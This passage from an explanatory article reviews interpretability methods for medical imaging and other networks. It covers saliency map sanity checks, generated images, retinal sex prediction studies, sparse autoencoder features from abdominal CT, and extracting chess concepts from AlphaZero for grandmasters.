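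Methods that leave the slopes unmodified do better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested eight methods and found that all the unmodified-slope methods among them produce different maps when the network's weights are randomized. For integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to nearly zero once the last layer was randomized.

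The tests also have a weakness, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). If every image contains a single object on a plain background, most methods will mark that object whatever the network's weights, because there is little else to mark. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The maps from these networks marked the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain slopes both passed this version of the test.

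A failed weight-randomisation test may therefore reflect the images as well as the method. Passing is also limited evidence, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would produce a new map for new weights too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test and takes low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the marked areas are what its model uses, but the result only rules out a map that ignores the weights.

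Even a correct map shows only which region the model used. If it marks the optic disc, the disc might be larger, brighter or sharper-edged in men, and the map does not show which. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Discovery and Clinical Validation* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that these maps do not show how a region contributes to the prediction, and that the maps for different classes may overlap. A marked region may also contain only a suppressor variable, which cancels noise elsewhere.

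### Before-and-after images

Generated images can suggest what it is about a region that matters. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of a photograph to raise one of its outputs:

new pixel = old pixel + η × (slope of the "male" output for that pixel)

After many such steps, the network scores the photograph as more male. However, the same method produces adversarial examples, so without further constraints the photograph may look unchanged to a person. Researchers therefore add regularisation, such as repeated slight blurring, which suppresses fine noise and favours larger, smoother changes.

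Delavari and colleagues applied this to male and female retinas. The more "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling the main blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper and stood out more. In the more "female" versions, the disc faded. The researchers tried various settings and kept those whose results were easiest to interpret. This is reasonable for collecting ideas, but it favours features people can already recognise.

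Another approach trains a second network, a generator, to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers. Researchers change one number at a time, find the changes that most affect the classifier, and show experts the images before and after each of these changes. These comparisons can be misleading because the generator may change two features together when the classifier uses only one, for example if wide vessels and a dark background usually occur together in its training images. Sun and colleagues also warn that such generated images can be unrealistic or low-resolution.

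A single pair of images may also show only one of several changes that lead to the same prediction. If both pixels of the edge detector are grey, brightening either one creates an edge. Researchers who saw only the left pixel brightened might conclude that the network detects a bright left side.

The best check is to turn the visible change into a measurement and look for the same difference in real images that were not used to train the network or choose the hypothesis.

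### Where the retina differs between men and women

The retina is a good case for comparing these methods because researchers know it contains information about a person's sex but began with little idea where. Poplin and colleagues' network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, and its saliency maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of images and the blood vessels in 71%. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated that result. A year later, Korot and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank photographs with a network that clinicians had built without writing code.

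On photographs from a London eye hospital, Korot and colleagues' network was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea. This suggests that the fovea matters for the prediction, but eyes with foveal disease may also differ elsewhere or be harder to photograph well.

In 2021 Ilanchezian and colleagues tested whether the network needs to combine information from distant parts of the image, such as the disc and the far edge of the retina. They used a BagNet, which scores each small patch of an image separately and then averages the scores. It did about as well as a standard network that can combine distant parts, so most of the usable information must be available in small details.

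A BagNet also provides a map of the scores it gives to each patch of the image. Its prediction is the average of these scores, so they determine the output, whereas a saliency map has to be tested to check that it reflects what the model used. The optic disc supplied most of the evidence for "male", and the macula, the area around the fovea, supplied most of the evidence for "female". But each patch still passes through a deep network, and Ilanchezian and colleagues could not say which features of these areas made the difference.

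Patch scores may still be useful to doctors. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a similar network for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina. Six ophthalmologists judged photographs first without help, then with the network's prediction and confidence, and then with the addition of up to twelve boxes around the most influential patches. Comparing the last two conditions separates the value of the explanation from that of the prediction. However, the ophthalmologists already knew what the disease looks like, so they could judge for themselves whether a box contained a sign of it.

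### From maps to measurements

Researchers can also start from known anatomy. A Japanese group measured retinal properties that ophthalmologists already recognised and combined them in a simple statistical model to predict sex. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that this model, from an earlier study, reached an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. Women's photographs were brighter in green and blue than men's, their optic discs were more oval, and an artery in the upper outer part of the retina ran closer to the fovea.

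Delavari and colleagues object that this group tested about 40 properties on the same data without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether a network uses any of these properties.

In their own study, they used the saliency maps and the altered photographs to form 14 hypotheses, such as "male eyes have more vessel branches". They measured all 14 properties in 100 new photographs, then measured the nine most promising again in another 400. The table gives the standardised difference between men and women at each stage.

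| Property | First 100 photographs | Next 400 | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
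| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every difference shrank, most by more than two thirds. This is expected when researchers pick the largest differences from a small sample, because chance has usually exaggerated them. Without the second set of photographs, four false or negligible differences would have counted as discoveries.

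The optic disc is a good example of how little can be learned from a map alone. The maps marked it and the altered images changed it, yet its area, brightness and edge sharpness did not differ reliably between the sexes. The ring of retina just outside the disc was darker in men.

Some of the confirmed differences are less certain than others. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests and the same correction, the differences in the branches, the branching points and the ring would remain statistically significant, but those in vessel length and vessel coverage would not. The 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so some patients contributed both eyes. This makes the results look slightly more certain than they are.

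### How much the named features recover

The confirmed differences are small. The best one, in the number of branching points, gives an AUC of only 0.58 by the earlier formula for weak cues. If all five were independent, their combined difference would be 0.55 and their AUC about 0.65. The actual combined AUC is probably lower, because the five cannot be independent when a retina with more branching points also has more branches.

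Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The lesson took about 15 minutes, starting with a short illustrated presentation. Participants then picked the male eye in each of 50 pairs of photographs, seeing the right answer after each choice. They judged 100 pairs before the lesson and 100 afterwards, without feedback. The share of pairs people get right can be compared directly with an AUC.

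| Who or what judged the photographs | AUC, or share of pairs right |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before the lesson | 0.52 |
| Number of branching points alone | 0.58 |
| All five confirmed properties, if independent | 0.65 |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 0.66 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, same hospital | 0.73 |
| Known clinical measurements, young adults | 0.78 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 0.93 |
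| Poplin and colleagues' network | 0.97 |

The comparison is rough because the people and photographs differed between studies. After the lesson, the ophthalmologists had closed about 70% of the gap between guessing and the performance of the network that inspired the lesson, but only about a third of the gap between guessing and the performance of Poplin and colleagues' network. People therefore still haven't named most of what the best network extracts. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* likewise describes the features behind these predictions as elusive, despite heat maps and measurements.

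The participants learned something, but perhaps not only the named differences. The study had no group that received the 50 corrected pairs without the presentation, so it can't rule out that some people picked up cues of their own. Such cues could explain why participants did slightly better than the five measurements would allow. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people had absorbed everything the method extracted from the network, because their accuracy was similar, but similar accuracy doesn't show that they used the same features.

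The newcomers also rose from 52% to 66%, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of day-old chicks, whose sex is hard to determine. Once researchers had identified one telling feature and explained it, novices quickly matched professional chick sexers. In both cases, finding the feature was harder than learning to use it.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

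The retina study needed people to notice a pattern in the maps and images before anyone could measure it. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features automatically. Its input is a representation x from a network that has already been trained. The calculation has three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for every feature in a large list: z = W_enc x + b.
2. It keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
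3. The decoder rebuilds the representation from the remaining scores: x̂ = W_dec z + c.

Here b and c are constants, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss |x − x̂|², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt representation. This autoencoder may have thousands of units but can use only a few for any one input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder passes every input through a small set of units.

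The earlier layer stored three features in two units, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An input that contains only the second feature has the representation (−0.5, 0.87). If K is 1 and the autoencoder's list contains the layer's real directions, the scores are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The autoencoder keeps the 1 and rebuilds the representation exactly. If its list contained the two units instead, it could keep the 0.87 but not the −0.5, and the loss would be 0.25. Gradient descent reduces the loss, so it tends to move the list towards the real directions.

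The autoencoder works best when features rarely occur together. If the first two features are both present, the representation is (0.5, 0.87), and with K = 1 the autoencoder can keep only one. If two features nearly always occur together, training may never separate them, because one combined entry in the list gives a low loss and uses only one of the K places.

The loss includes no term for whether people can understand a feature. Researchers hope that features active on few inputs will also have a single meaning, but they have to test this for each feature.

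### Features from abdominal scans

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied this method to data from 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital. Each patient had undergone abdominal CT, which produces a three-dimensional image from X-rays. One existing network represented each scan as 2,048 numbers, and two others represented the radiologist's report and the patient's laboratory values. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each type of data, with K = 40 and room for 8,192 features.

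They chose a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls. It must also rebuild the representation from only the first 128, 512 and 2,048 features, which encourages the early features to capture broad findings and the later ones to add detail. The three autoencoders found 343 features in the images, 627 in the laboratory values and 3,315 in the reports, for a total of 4,285.

Holland and colleagues then tested which features predicted disease. For each feature and each of 141 diagnoses, they checked whether patients with a higher value were more likely to receive that diagnosis for the first time one to four years after the scan. They repeated the analysis on patients from other groups without retraining anything.

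| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of feature and diagnosis tested | 604,185 |
| Pairs with a significant association | 4,463, involving 397 features |
| Reproduced in other patients at the same hospital | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| Reproduced at a community hospital | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Reproduced at the Mayo Clinic, without laboratory features | 1,701 of 3,109 (54.7%) |
| Still significant at the first hospital after adjustment for confounders | 1,198 (26.8%) |

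The significance threshold was 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, which makes even one false association unlikely. This threshold and the high rates of reproduction are good evidence that most of the correlations are real. But a confounded correlation is also real and will usually reappear at another hospital, so the 26.8% is more informative for anyone looking for an independent sign of disease.

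For example, ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen) predicts liver cancer partly because cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) causes both. The feature for ascites initially predicted 68 diagnoses, but 54 of these associations disappeared after the adjustment. By contrast, a feature for cirrhosis itself kept six of its nine associations with liver disease.

The researchers adjusted each association for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other features that predicted the same diagnosis. They left out any feature whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more, since it might measure the same thing or lie on the path from the tested feature to the disease. They chose that limit by inspection and acknowledge that the results were sensitive to it. The method may still accept an association that reflects something nobody recorded, or reject one that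 is causal.

The features also improved predictions. For 21 diagnoses, Holland and colleagues built models from markers in the medical literature, which had an average AUC of 0.749 on new patients. Adding ten Glyph features for each diagnosis raised the average to 0.774. Predictions for dementia did not improve; the AUC was 0.871 before and 0.870 after.

### Naming the features

To name a feature, the researchers gave a language model data from 20 patients in whom it was strongly active and 20 in whom it was not, and had the model describe the difference in one sentence. To test the description, they gave the model 40 new patients in random order and had it use the description to pick out the 20 in whom the feature was active. They called the feature interpretable if at least 75% of the model's answers were right. Guessing would reach 75% about twice in a thousand attempts, but a description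 can pass even if a quarter of the answers based on it are wrong.

By this measure, 88.6% of the report features were interpretable, compared with 52.5% of the image features. The gap is partly due to the method. For image features, the language model worked from the radiologists' reports, so it could name only findings the radiologists had written down.

The feature I76 failed this test even though it predicted later pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Radiologists looked at the scans in which it was most active and saw severely distended, fluid-filled bowels. The link to infection made medical sense because earlier research had linked blocked bowels to the spread of gut bacteria. The feature was easy for people to see, but radiologists had not mentioned it consistently in their reports.

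Feature I87 is harder to explain, and radiologists could not identify what it responds to. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and 52 of these associations remained after the adjustment. They covered all 11 groups of disease in the study. At least three quarters of the original 96 reappeared in every other group of patients.

Holland and colleagues tried to find which parts of the scan I87 depended on by covering cubes 36 mm wide and recording how far the feature's value fell. In 15 patients, the drop was concentrated around the liver, the spleen, the veins that connect them and the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine). I87 also correlated with earlier gallbladder removal. But it still predicted many diagnoses when the researchers separated patients by gallbladder surgery, cirrhosis and other liver problems, although the results varied between subgroups.

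They suggest that the network may have found a sign of disease that medicine does not yet recognise. I87 may instead combine several ordinary findings that the autoencoder failed to separate, which Holland and colleagues say happened with some other features. It may also reflect general ill health, given how many unrelated diseases it predicts, or the timing of the scan. Most of these patients had received a contrast agent, and the brightness of the liver, spleen and nearby veins depends on how far the agent has travelled, which depends on the patient's circulation. Researchers could test the timing explanation by scanning the same patients at several moments after the injection.

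Some of Glyph's features correspond to tubes, drains and traces of surgery rather than signs of disease. A network could use these as shortcuts, so naming them is valuable because it lets researchers check whether a prediction depends on them.

### Applying the methods to MRI

MRI intensities, unlike those of CT, have no fixed scale, which would create an additional problem for a sparse autoencoder. If it were trained on scans from several hospitals, some of its features might represent differences between scanners. Researchers would have to test each feature on scans of the same person from different machines.

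Sun and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find the parts of a brain MRI scan that mattered most for identifying the type of tumour, then calculated standard measures of shape, brightness and texture within those parts. This turns a map into numbers with clear definitions, much as Delavari and colleagues did for the retina, but without needing a person to propose each hypothesis.

Four simple classifiers that used only measurements from the overlap between the tumour and the marked area had AUCs between 0.924 and 0.947, which was 0.6% to 3.0% better than with measurements from the whole tumour. The marked areas therefore contained most of the useful information, but the gain is too small to show whether other parts of the tumour would work as well. A comparison with randomly chosen parts of equal size would help to answer that. For kidney tumours on CT, using only the overlap generally made the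 predictions worse, perhaps because the shape of the whole tumour matters more there.

Before-and-after MRI images already exist, such as Mauri and colleagues' images of artificially aged brains. Because their model is linear, people can read its effect map directly. But the networks that predict tumour enhancement or a person's sex from an MRI scan are nonlinear, and no comparable formula exists for them.

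### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Retinal photographs and scans have fixed labels, but in chess researchers can also test whether a feature helps somebody make better decisions. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In 2025, Schut and colleagues published a method for extracting concepts from it that people might not know:

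1. They collected positions in which AlphaZero's search had found a strong continuation and a clearly weaker one.
2. They recorded the network's representations along both continuations.
3. They looked for a direction in the representation along which the strong continuation always scored higher than the weak one, using as few units as possible.
4. They chose positions that illustrated this direction especially well.

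For example, suppose two strong continuations have the representations (2, 1) and (3, 0), and their weak counterparts have (1, 1) and (1, 2), respectively. The first unit is higher for the strong continuation in both pairs, so it is a candidate concept. The second unit is not a candidate, because it is equal in the first pair and lower for the strong continuation in the second.

Many directions found in this way could be accidental or impossible to learn, so Schut and colleagues first tried to teach each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. They kept a concept only if training on the example positions helped the weaker version choose better moves in new positions involving that concept. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and discarded concepts that already seemed to be present in human play.

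Four leading grandmasters then tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in puzzles that illustrated the same concepts, and tried new ones. They saw only the moves and the variations behind them, with no explanation in words. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first set.

The study had four players, a few puzzles for each concept and no comparison group, so the improvement could be partly due to practice with this kind of puzzle or to differences in difficulty. The test with the weaker program is stronger evidence that something can be learned from the examples, because researchers can repeat it and compare the results with training on randomly chosen positions. Nobody has to put the concept into words, so the test would also work for features like I87 if researchers can find enough clear examples.
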